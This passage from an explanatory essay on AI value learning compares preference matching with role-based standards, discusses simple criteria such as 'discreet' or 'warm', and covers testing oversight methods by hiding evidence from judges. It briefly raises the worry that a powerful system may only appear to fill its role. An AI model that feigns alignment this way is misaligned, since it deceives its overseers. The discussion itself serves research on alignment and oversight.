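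The difference shows up even in the card program. Suppose the owner would enjoy a card that jokes about her aunt's illness in front of the whole family. A system that matches her preferences should write it, but one that follows the standards of a good card writer might decline, or at least suggest something kinder, because discretion is part of the job and the card affects the aunt too.

Simple criteria also have a more permanent role under this view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods mix judgements about a particular norm with judgements about what someone prefers all things considered. Asking "which card is more discreet?" avoids this, and people who would choose different cards may still give the same answer. Sparrow's rules were a step in this direction, though DeepMind's researchers wrote them without negotiating with everyone affected.

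The proposal works best for roles that people already understand. Doctors and translators have standards that took generations to develop, but a general-purpose AI assistant has no such history. Its role also covers almost everything a person might ask about, so describing the ideal assistant may be nearly as hard as describing good values. The objections about powerful systems still apply, because defining a role doesn't protect anyone from a system that only appears to fill it. The paper describes its arguments as brief and open to challenge, and presents them more as a research agenda than a proof.

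### What simple criteria are still good for

When Christiano and Shah wrote their essays, teaching a machine what "cheerful" means was itself a research problem. Language models can now judge many such qualities from a sentence. A commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?* saw this as a modest reason for hope, because developers can reward any criteria they can describe, including ethical ones, instead of only what people say they prefer.

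This also makes the Armstrong–Mindermann problem less pressing in practice. People often write about what others want and which of their choices are mistakes, so a model trained on that writing has probably learned many of the shared assumptions that choices alone don't reveal. The theorem still holds, because writing is also behaviour and a system has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. But that assumption is easier to accept than a detailed theory of human irrationality.

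There is now much less reason to collect comparisons just to teach a system a simple quality. The better reason to study such qualities is that people can check the answers. Researchers can measure how often a model's reading of "warm" differs from its owner's, whether the difference grows when they use that reading to train a policy, and what else the training changes. They can't yet do this for ideas of a good life, because they have no agreed answers to compare with.

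Cotra's worry that such tasks are too easy is fair if the aim is only to get a system to recognise the quality. It is weaker if the aim is for the system's outputs to have that quality almost without exception, which Redwood didn't achieve even with a criterion as plain as injury. Researchers can also make the judging as hard as they like by hiding evidence from the judge. If an oversight method can't help the judge find the card about the lost garden, which the experimenter can already identify, there is little reason to trust it on questions that nobody can answer.
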